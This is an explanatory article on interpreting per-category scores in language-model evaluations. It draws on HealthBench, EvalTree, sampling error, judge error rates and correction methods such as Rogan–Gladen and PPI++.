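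A theme's name can also be misleading. The 35.2% for context seeking covers only accuracy and completeness, so it doesn't measure how well the Overviews asked for missing information.

Models that make opposite mistakes can get almost the same score on a theme. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that a majority of physicians agreed on the urgency of 453 of the emergency conversations. They considered 139 cases emergencies and 134 non-emergencies, while the other 180 depended on further information. A model that treated every case as an emergency would be right 31% of the time, and one that treated none as an emergency would be right 30% of the time. Their urgency scores would not show that the first needs to recommend emergency care less often and the second more often.

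### HealthBench's axes

*Medmarks* (2026) defines accuracy as factual correctness and agreement with medical consensus, and completeness as including all necessary and safety-relevant information. It defines context awareness as responding to the user's situation and asking for clarification when needed. Its other two axes are communication quality and instruction following.

Hisada and colleagues scored 18 models by axis on their 79 conversations adapted to Japan. These are the results for four of them:

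| Axis | Criteria | GPT-6.1-Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6-Luna | gpt-oss-120b | Average of 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 301 | 0.654 | 0.659 | 0.577 | 0.511 | 0.505 |
| Completeness | 442 | 0.528 | 0.623 | 0.430 | 0.589 | 0.489 |
| Context awareness | 162 | 0.674 | 0.557 | 0.519 | 0.347 | 0.379 |
| Communication quality | 75 | 0.765 | 0.694 | 0.835 | 0.462 | 0.577 |
| Instruction following | 41 | 0.684 | 0.719 | 0.690 | 0.725 | 0.717 |
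| **Overall** | – | **0.574** | **0.613** | **0.498** | **0.485** | **0.451** |

GPT-6-Luna and gpt-oss-120b have nearly the same total score but different weaknesses. Luna scores much higher on communication and also higher on context awareness, while gpt-oss-120b scores higher on completeness. Luna's lead on communication is more than twice as large as gpt-oss-120b's lead on completeness, but completeness has about six times as many criteria, so the two leads nearly cancel out in the total. If all five axes counted equally, Luna would lead by 0.61 to 0.53.

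A model's lowest-scoring axis may not be its main weakness, because some axes are harder than others. Claude Opus 5.5 scores lowest on context awareness, but its 0.557 is far above the average of 0.379 for that axis. Luna's 0.430 on completeness is more worrying because it is below the axis average, even though Luna's total score is above average. These comparisons require the same judge for every model, since two judges can differ by several points on the same model.

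Hisada and colleagues also measured how closely the ranking of models on each axis matched the overall ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 to 0.78 on the axes about medical content, but only 0.33 on communication and 0.18 on instruction following. A good total is therefore weak evidence that a model communicates well or follows instructions. The low figure for instruction following may be partly due to chance, because the models' scores are fairly close and depend on only 41 criteria.

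### Fixed and discovered categories

HealthBench's themes and axes are fixed categories, chosen in advance. Fixed categories make it easy to compare models and track progress, but a weakness that doesn't match any of them can go unnoticed. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) sorted 3,692 HealthBench prompts by purpose instead of theme and found 729 about medication, including 170 about dosing. A model that often gets doses wrong might lose only a few points in each of several themes, and a reader couldn't tell from those scores that dosing was the problem.

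Hisada and colleagues found a similar benefit from regrouping criteria. They grouped together 335 criteria that they had adapted to Japanese healthcare, more than 80% of which belong to accuracy or completeness. Qwen3-8B scored 0.317 overall but only 0.211 on this group. Qwen3-Swallow-8B-SFT, a version trained further on Japanese text, scored 0.425 overall and 0.385 on the group, so the largest improvement came where the original model had been especially weak. The 32-billion-parameter version improved much less on the group, from 0.301 to 0.365.

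Choosing a useful new category by hand requires someone to suspect the weakness first. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that finds categories automatically. Its categories for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, showed that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships involving trigonometry.

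EvalTree works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each question and its solution, then writes a phrase describing the skill that the question requires.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that similar skills have similar lists. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into two to ten groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly. It then divides each group in the same way, which produces a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and single questions at the bottom.
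3. The language model describes each group, or node, by summarizing the descriptions of the smaller groups below it.
4. EvalTree calculates the tested model's accuracy at every node.
5. A statistical test identifies nodes where accuracy is clearly below a threshold *τ* that the developer chooses. The descriptions of the selected nodes form the weakness profile.

For a node with *n* questions, of which the model answered *s* correctly, the test calculates how likely a result this low would be if the model's true accuracy were *τ*:

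$$P(X \le s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s} \binom{n}{i}\, \tau^{i}(1-\tau)^{n-i}$$

The node counts as weak if this probability is below 0.05. With a threshold of 60%, a model that solves 16 of 40 questions has a probability of 0.008, so the node counts as weak. Solving two of five questions is also 40% accuracy, but the probability is 0.32, which is too high to conclude that the node is weak.

EvalTree selects a node only if the node and every group directly below it with at least 20 questions fall below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model solves 45 of 100 algebra questions, made up of 35 of 50 on simple equations and 10 of 50 on polynomials. Algebra as a whole is below the threshold, but simple equations aren't, so EvalTree doesn't report algebra and moves down the tree to examine polynomials. The result is usually more specific than a fixed category, though a cluster of similar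 phrases may not correspond to one real skill.

### Finding planted weaknesses

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on a simulated model. They chose ten weaknesses for the MATH benchmark, such as prime factorization and geometric probability, and randomly decided whether the model got each question right. It had a 70% chance on a question that involved none of these weaknesses. Each weakness a question involved multiplied that chance by 0.2, so one reduced it to 14% and two to 2.8%.

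They compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 solved and 50 failed questions and asks it to name likely weaknesses. QualEval sorts all the questions into 20 categories without subdividing them. Each method produced ten weaknesses:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

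Precision is the share of questions under a reported weakness that involved a planted weakness, averaged over the reported weaknesses. Recall is the share of questions under a planted weakness that the reported weaknesses covered, averaged over the planted weaknesses. QualEval covered almost everything because its categories are very broad, but this also makes them of little use for identifying what is wrong. For example, one planted weakness was using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree named these formulas, while QualEval reported a general weakness in solving linear, polynomial and quadratic equations.

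EvalTree is clearly better when a developer needs a specific diagnosis, but it missed about a fifth of the affected questions. The planted weaknesses were also severe, and even the mildest that Zeng and colleagues tested halved the model's chance of success. GPT-4o mini's drop from 75.1% to 49.1% is smaller, so real weaknesses may be harder to find.

### Collecting data for the weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis helps developers improve a model, using Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on DS-1000, a set of Python data science problems. With a threshold of 40%, EvalTree found nine weaknesses in the first model and five in the second. For each model, GPT-4o mini then wrote 128 training examples, each aimed at a randomly chosen weakness.

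The researchers compared training data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found with the same amount of data from three other sources: a general description of the benchmark, the weaknesses TextDiff found, and the weaknesses QualEval found. They trained each version five times and tested it on questions EvalTree hadn't used. The EvalTree data produced the highest accuracy on both benchmarks. The table also includes a version of EvalTree with a different clustering algorithm.

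| Training data | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| EvalTree's weaknesses | 52.4% | 36.9% |
| EvalTree's weaknesses, different clustering | 52.9% | 33.4% |

On MATH, the gain of 3.7 points was 2.5 times the gain from the general description, so the latter must have been about 1.5 points. EvalTree's data did slightly better than the benchmark questions used for the diagnosis, although those questions were more similar to the test questions. This is good evidence that knowing a model's weaknesses can make a small amount of training data more useful. The clustering also matters, since the alternative version lost almost half the gain on DS-1000.

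These accuracies cover the whole test set, so they don't show whether the models improved mainly in the areas that EvalTree identified. Both models are also small and old, and a stronger model wrote their training data. A developer working on the strongest available model would have to get good examples from somewhere else, such as experts.

Developers can also target failures without describing them. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *MedPsy*, had small medical models attempt each training question five times after a first round of reinforcement learning. The second round used the questions a model had failed every time, plus half as many that it could answer. This is simpler than building a tree, but it only reuses existing questions. Developers can also use a description such as "calculating doses for children" to decide what new questions to write.

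### Category scores during training

Developers can also compare category scores across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Rao and Callison-Burch did this while training Qwen3-4B on AdvancedIF prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45.

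The criteria were sorted into categories by keyword, and the pass rate for each category was calculated at each checkpoint. Pass rates for criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most up to step 25, while the model continued to fail some criteria about content and facts. If this pattern is real, a developer could add prompts that require more difficult content instead of training for longer.

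Rao and Callison-Burch call this breakdown exploratory. The rates at each checkpoint come from only four prompts with eight answers each. With an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, they cover about 30 different criteria across all the categories. The overall improvement is also uncertain. When GPT-5.4 mini graded new answers from the original model and the step-25 checkpoint, the difference was 0.023 instead of 0.039 and wasn't statistically significant.

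Another experiment used the marks to improve a model's instructions instead of its weights. Llama 3.1 8B wrote reviews of ten scientific papers, and a judge marked each review on ten criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the average score was 0.47. A second language model rewrote the instruction after reading which criteria the reviews had failed and why, and the score rose to 0.85, close to the 0.82 achieved with an expert's instructions.

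The scores for separate criteria show two problems that are not visible in this large gain. The share of reviews that were concise enough fell from 100% to 50%, apparently because the new instructions asked for so much detail. Between 40% and 60% of the reviews still misrepresented the paper. Per-criterion scores are therefore useful after a change as well as before it, since they can show what got worse.

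### Why did the model fail?

A developer can use a low category score to decide which answers to examine and what kind of data might help, but the score alone doesn't explain the failures. Model B in the first example might give poor answers about emergencies because it lacks medical knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't recognize that a situation is urgent. Adding medical facts to the training data could fix the first problem but probably not the second.

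A low category score may reflect what graders prefer rather than a weakness in the model. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B on a group of prompts about communication in sensitive situations. Almost 20% of these prompts were toxic, compared with 5% in the whole dataset. When one answer was toxic and the other wasn't, voters chose the toxic one 87% of the time in this group. GPT-4 ranked low largely because it refused toxic requests, and training it to rank higher on this category would have made it less safe.

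Rubrics can cause a similar problem. Hisada and colleagues had 18 models answer a question about chest pain three times each, then graded the answers with a direct translation of a HealthBench rubric. All 54 answers failed the criterion about calling an ambulance, because the rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. With a rubric adapted to Japan, 48 of the same answers passed.

Sorting failures by type can help a developer find their cause. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents that work with electronic health records, groups its tasks by medical specialty and separately classifies agents' failed steps. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by up to 17 points within a specialty group, but the same type of failure accounts for about half of each model's failed steps. Fixing that type of failure might therefore help both models more than extra data on their weakest specialties.

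Developers can then test a suspected cause. If they think a model gives wrong doses because it doesn't know them, they can add the correct dosing table to the prompt and ask again. A model that still gets the dose wrong must have another problem, such as misreading the table or miscalculating.

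## When is a low category score a real weakness?

Before looking for the cause of a low category score, a developer needs to know whether the model is really weak in that category. The score can also be low by chance, if the category has few prompts, or because the judge wrongly fails good answers there more often than in other categories. Uncertainty estimates and statistical tests help account for chance, but only 16.0% of the 445 language model benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used either to compare results.

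### How far chance can move a score

For a pass rate *p* on *n* prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model passes 70% of 40 prompts, the margin of error is 14 points, so its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%. With 400 prompts, the margin is 4.5 points. The difference between two categories' scores is less certain than either score. With 40 prompts in each category and pass rates near 70%, its margin of error is about 20 points.

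Rubrics provide several verdicts per prompt, which can make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose 40 prompts have eight criteria each, for 320 verdicts. A model that misunderstands a prompt will probably fail several of its criteria at once, so the later verdicts on a prompt add less information than the first. If the verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for correlated judges applies here too, and the 320 verdicts are worth

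$$\frac{320}{1 + (8-1)\times 0.3} \approx 103$$

independent ones. At a pass rate of 70%, the margin is then 8.8 points, not the 5.0 that 320 independent verdicts would give. Adding more criteria to these 40 prompts could never make them worth more than 40/0.3, or about 133 verdicts, so new prompts help much more. Developers who don't know the correlation can estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole prompts, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies.

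The categories of well-known benchmarks are often small enough for sampling error to matter. RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge can pick the best of four answers, has between 159 and 495 prompts in each of its five main categories. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, added one sentence of advice for each category to a GPT-5.4 judge's instructions. Its accuracy rose by 12.0 points on maths but fell from 34.0% to 32.1% on precise instruction following. That category has 159 prompts and a margin of error of about 7 points, so the drop is no reason to think the advice did harm.

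False alarms also become more likely as the number of categories grows. If ten independent categories have the same true pass rate and a developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *EvalTree* runs a test at each node, so it has the same problem when the tree is large.

The lowest score is especially misleading on its own. If the true pass rate is 70% in all ten categories and each has 40 prompts, the lowest score will be about 59% on average and the highest about 81%. If the developer then trains the model on the lowest category and tests it again with new prompts, the score will probably rise to about 70% even if the training did nothing.

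One remedy is to test each of the ten categories at the 0.5% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But this widens the margin for 40 prompts from 14 points to 20, so the developer will miss more real weaknesses. If new prompts are available, it is better to use the first set to choose one suspicious category and then test only that category on the new prompts.

### Whether a category adds anything to the total

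Exam designers face a similar problem when they report a student's algebra score next to the total. In 2008, Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, proposed a test of whether such a subscore is worth reporting. The test compares how well the observed subscore and the observed total predict the student's true subscore, which is the average the student would get over an unlimited number of similar questions. The total can be the better predictor because it covers many more questions.

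The subscore adds value if

$$\text{rel}_s > \rho^2\,\text{rel}_x$$

Here rel*ₛ* and rel*ₓ* are the reliabilities of the subscore and the total, the shares of their variance that reflect real differences between students. *ρ* is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The left side is the share of variance in true subscores that the observed subscore can predict, and the right side is the share that the observed total can predict.

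The same reasoning applies to language models, with models in place of students. Suppose scores on dosing questions have a reliability of 0.60, total scores have a reliability of 0.95, and the true dosing and total scores have a correlation of 0.90. The total then predicts 0.90² × 0.95 = 77% of the variance in true dosing scores, while the dosing score predicts only 60%. The total is therefore the better guide for a developer who wants to know which of two models is better at dosing. Tripling the number of dosing questions would raise the reliability of the dosing score to about 0.82 and make that score the better guide. The dosing score would also be the better guide with the original questions if the true correlation were only 0.60, because the total would then predict just 34% of the variance.

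On the Japanese version of HealthBench, the instruction-following scores had little in common with the overall ranking. To find out whether those scores are mostly noise, researchers could split the prompts at random into two halves and check whether the models that do well on one half also do well on the other.

Haberman's test applies to a group of models, so it can miss a weakness that only one of them has. If 17 models have dosing scores that closely follow their totals and the 18th fails nearly every dosing question, the total may still be the better predictor on average, even though the 18th model is clearly weak at dosing.

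### Judge preferences that more prompts can't remove

These margins treat the judge's verdicts as correct. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how small a difference a benchmark can detect when the judge is also a source of error. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each) from 0 to 5, and repeated each score three times. For a single run, the error variance of a system's average score is

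$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_i n_j}$$

with *n*ᵢ prompts and *n*ⱼ judges. The first term covers systems that do better on some prompts than on others, compared with their rivals. The second covers judges that favour particular systems, and the third covers everything else. The smallest detectable difference between two systems is $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$.

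The second term doesn't depend on the number of prompts. Suppose the three variances are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.60. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference is 0.68 points for 30 prompts and 0.48 for 3,000. With three judges and 30 prompts, it is 0.45, so adding two judges helps slightly more than adding 2,970 prompts.

On real data, the smallest difference that one judge could detect with 30 prompts was 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. Even with unlimited prompts, it would have been 0.40 to 1.09 points. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was only 0.28 points. Many categories have about 30 prompts, so a developer who uses one judge to compare two models on a category of that size can expect to detect only large differences.

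The limits depend on which judges are in the panel. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part questions, a single judge's reliability could reach at most 0.60 when the analysis included all nine judges and 0.80 when it included only the six current ones. The limit rose to 0.99 when judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Developers would therefore have to run every comparison in both orders.

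More judges don't help with preferences that all of them share, such as being too strict about medical disclaimers.

### Judges are more accurate on some categories than others

*RubricEval* sorts its test cases by type of criterion, and judges' accuracy varies widely between types. These are some of the results for *RubricEval*:

| Type of criterion | GPT-4o | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
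| Order of items | 61.3% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Format and structure | 66.8% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| Completing the task | 66.3% | 72.4% | 86.6% |
| Keeping to a role | 72.0% | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| Style and tone | 79.0% | 79.0% | 87.0% |

Of the criterion types, order is the one GPT-4o judges least accurately and gpt-oss-120b judges most accurately, so the choice of judge can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose a model actually meets 80% of the criteria in each of two types, order and tone, and that within each type, each judge is equally accurate on met and unmet criteria. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model would score 57% on order and 67% on tone, so it would look weak at ordering. With gpt-oss-120b, the model would score 77% on order and 72% on tone, so it would look slightly weaker on tone.

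The gaps are probably smaller in ordinary use, because *RubricEval* consists of cases on which judges had disagreed. Its reference labels also come mostly from other models, so some apparent errors may be correct verdicts. GPT-4o is old, but newer judges also have uneven accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 human-labelled criteria for research reports and for records of coding agents at work. The table gives balanced accuracy on the coding criteria for four of the judges.

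| Judge | Task | Planning | Tools | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 72.1 | 86.0 |

Some of these differences could be chance. Only about 92 of the coding criteria concern tools, and agents failed 17% of coding criteria overall. If they failed the same share of tool criteria, each judge's specificity comes from about 16 labels, and one more mistake on those labels would lower its balanced accuracy by about 3 points. Chance could explain many of the smaller gaps, but Claude Sonnet's 18-point deficit to Gemini is too large.

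The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. In a sample of mistakes that Peng and colleagues read, GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding, where it often treated optional steps as requirements, and too lenient on research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning. A developer who used it to grade both would get coding scores that were too low and research scores that were too high. Gemini and Claude Opus were too lenient on coding because they sometimes overlooked missing steps.

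A second judge can expose some of these errors. On average, pairs of these three judges shared 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding. That overlap is low enough for a second judge to be useful, but higher than chance. If two judges each made independent errors on 10% of cases, they would share about 5% of the errors that either one made.

The choice of judge can matter even more when a category requires a judgement about risk. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess GPT-4o mini's replies to two groups of requests. The first group asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The second concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The judges' agreement on whether the English replies were safe, measured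 by Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.04 for the first group and 0.60 for the second.

Most judges considered nearly all the advice safe, so the prevalence problem lowers alpha. But Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe because it held that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Regulated advice would look like GPT-4o mini's most urgent weakness if Haiku were the judge, but would show no sign of a problem if GPT-4o mini judged its own replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results can't show which judge is right. Still, the disagreement shows that the developer has to decide what counts as safe advice before a score for this category is meaningful.

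### Correcting a pass rate with the judge's error rates

When people have labelled enough answers to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, developers can correct the pass rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges:

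$$\hat\pi = \frac{\hat p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Here *p̂* is the pass rate that the judge reports and *π̂* is the estimate of the true one. The denominator is Youden's J.

Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 80% on both billing and legal questions. The judge's specificity is 0.90 on both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 on billing questions and 0.75 on legal questions, perhaps because the judge fails correct legal answers that use unfamiliar wording. The judge's pass rates would then be 78% for billing and 62% for legal questions, a 16-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

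| | Billing | Legal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Judge's pass rate | 78% | 62% | 16 |
| Corrected with each category's own error rates | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Corrected with one shared sensitivity of 0.85 | 91% | 69% | 21 |

Using the average sensitivity for both categories widens the false gap. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from every score and divides by the same J, so whenever J is below 1, it widens every gap between categories, real or false. Developers who can't estimate error rates for each category are better off comparing categories by their uncorrected scores.

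The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Leaving out some adjustments for small samples, the standard error that Lee and colleagues use is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers marked only by the judge, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of other answers that people labelled as meeting and not meeting the criterion, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on those labelled answers. Suppose the judge marks 400 legal answers and people label another 100, of which 80 meet the criterion. The judge's uncorrected score of 62% has a margin of error of about 5 points, but the score corrected for the judge's errors, 80%, has a margin of 14 points.

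In this case, the developer would do better to ignore the judge and use the pass rate among the 100 human-labelled answers, which estimates the true pass rate with a margin of error of only 8 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge's estimate is more precise than the human labels alone, assuming that the judge can mark an unlimited number of answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 0.85. At 0.90, the corrected estimate is more precise for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

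### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines human labels with a judge's verdicts without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It measures the judge's offset on the human-labelled answers and subtracts it from the judge's pass rate on the rest:

$$\hat\pi = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(v_i - z_i)$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the judge's verdict on labelled answer *i* and *z*ᵢ is the human label. Suppose the judge passes 62% of the 400 unlabelled legal answers and 60 of the 100 labelled ones, and that people pass 78 of those 100. The judge is 18 points too strict on the labelled answers, so the estimated human pass rate is 62% + 18 points = 80%.

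A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, *λ*, that depends on how informative the judge is:

$$\hat\pi = \bar z + \lambda\,(\hat p - \bar v)$$

*z̄* and *v̄* are the human and judge pass rates on the labelled answers. Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 gives the human pass rate alone. For the legal questions, the variance is lowest when *λ* is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 78% + 0.35 × (62% − 60%) = 78.7%. The judge passes slightly fewer of the labelled answers than of the others, which suggests that the labelled answers are a little worse than average. PPI++ therefore adjusts the human pass rate slightly upwards.

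Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applied to the billing and legal questions, with 100 human labels and 400 other answers in each category, their formulas give these 95% margins:

| Method | Billing (sensitivity 0.95) | Legal (sensitivity 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.8 points | 7.8 points |
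| Rogan–Gladen | 7.3 | 14.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| PPI++ | 5.3 | 6.9 |

With the weaker judge, even ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge less weight. Chen and colleagues prove that no method is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight when the labels are met/not-met, the samples are large, and the human-labelled answers are a random sample of all the answers.

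They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels and GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are so wide that they give almost no information about which model won. The judges don't seem to have helped PPI++ much, since the usual formula would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 labeled human votes alone. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46.

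### Reusing labels from another model

An important advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it can use human labels of answers from a model other than the one under test. Suppose people labelled legal answers by an older model with a true pass rate of 40%. With a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90, the judge reports a pass rate of 36% for that model, an offset of −4 points. For the new model, whose true pass rate is 80%, the judge reports 62%, an offset of −18 points. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would raise the 62% only to 66%. Rogan–Gladen would return 80%, because the old labels give the right sensitivity and specificity.

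Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the true pass rate was 50% in the test set and between 25% and 75% in the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two pass rates differed. They assumed that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets.

Real judges don't always do so. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, estimated J separately for two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers:

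| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences between the two models could be due to chance in maths but are too large for that in biology, where Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The judges' error rates therefore depended on both the subject and the model, so a developer couldn't safely reuse labels from one subject for the other, or labels from one model's biology answers for the other model's.

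Correcting two models' scores with a shared calibration set can reverse their order. Suppose model A has a true pass rate of 60% and model B has 65%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80 on A's answers and 0.65 on B's, so the judge passes 56% of A's answers and 54.5% of B's. If the developer corrects both scores with the error rates from B's answers, A's score becomes 70% and B's 65%, which puts A 5 points ahead when it is really 5 points behind. Fiedler found a real case in biology, where correcting with shared error rates gave a clearly negative difference between the models although the true difference was positive.

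Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a shared correction. The difference should be close to zero, but Fiedler acknowledges that this isn't enough. For example, a judge might have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75 on one model's answers, and the reverse on another's. J is 0.70 for both. Yet if both models have a true pass rate of 80%, the judge passes 81% of the first model's answers and 61% of the second's. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer.

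PPI++ avoids the problem by using labels on each model's own answers, but those labels are expensive. Comparing two models on ten categories takes 2,000 labels, at 100 per category for each model. A developer can reduce the cost by labelling only the category that looks weak and one other for comparison.

### When the judge reports no defects

No correction to a judge's scores can recover defects if the judge reports none. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Their company, Lumivate, tests the agent on simulated conversations and uses an automatic check to pass or fail each one. The check failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects, such as items the agent had wrongly added to the cart.

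The Rogan–Gladen formula fails here. The check's sensitivity, the share of defects it catches, was zero in this batch. If its specificity is 1, the formula becomes (0 + 1 − 1)/(0 + 1 − 1), or 0/0. Prediction-powered inference still gives an answer, because the check's offset is the defect rate that people found, but that answer comes entirely from the human labels.

The cause was partly in the software. An LLM judge graded every conversation, but the pass/fail check didn't use those grades. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge's notes did describe many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, 125 had notes about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order.

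The judge's category scores would have misled the developers too. Its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization, so it had no suitable category for these bugs and recorded 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. A developer who saw the low tone score might have changed how the agent spoke instead of fixing how it handled orders. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people identified were in areas the rubric didn't cover, including safety and keeping track of the order.

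This is one company's account of one product, and the judge's notes were sorted by keyword search, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, the mismatch between the problems and the available categories is a good reason to read failed answers before acting on a category's name.

### The order of checks

The checks below start with the cheapest, so a developer can rule out many false weaknesses before paying for human labels.

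1. **Calculate the margin of error.** Treat the prompts, not the verdicts, as the sample, and allow for the number of categories. If chance could explain the gap, add prompts before doing anything else.
2. **Compare other models on the same category, using the same judge.** If they all score low, the category may simply be hard, or a criterion may be wrong.
3. **Read about 20 failed answers and the judge's reasons.** This can reveal a faulty criterion, a requirement that the judge invented, or a problem recorded under the wrong category. Reading some passed answers as well can reveal defects that the judge misses.
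4. **Grade the answers again with a judge from another company, one criterion at a time.** If the gap disappears or reverses, at least one of the judges is unreliable on this category. If it remains, the weakness is more likely to be real, but the judges may share a mistake.
5. **Have people label a random sample of answers to new prompts.** They should cover the suspicious category and one that looks strong, and shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. New prompts matter because the developer picked the category for its low score, which may have been partly bad luck. PPI++ can then combine these labels with the judge's verdicts on the remaining new answers.

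If the suspicious category still scores clearly lower after the last step, the developer has good reason to look for the cause and collect training data. If human graders disagree with the judge about that category, the developer should fix the judge or the rubric first.
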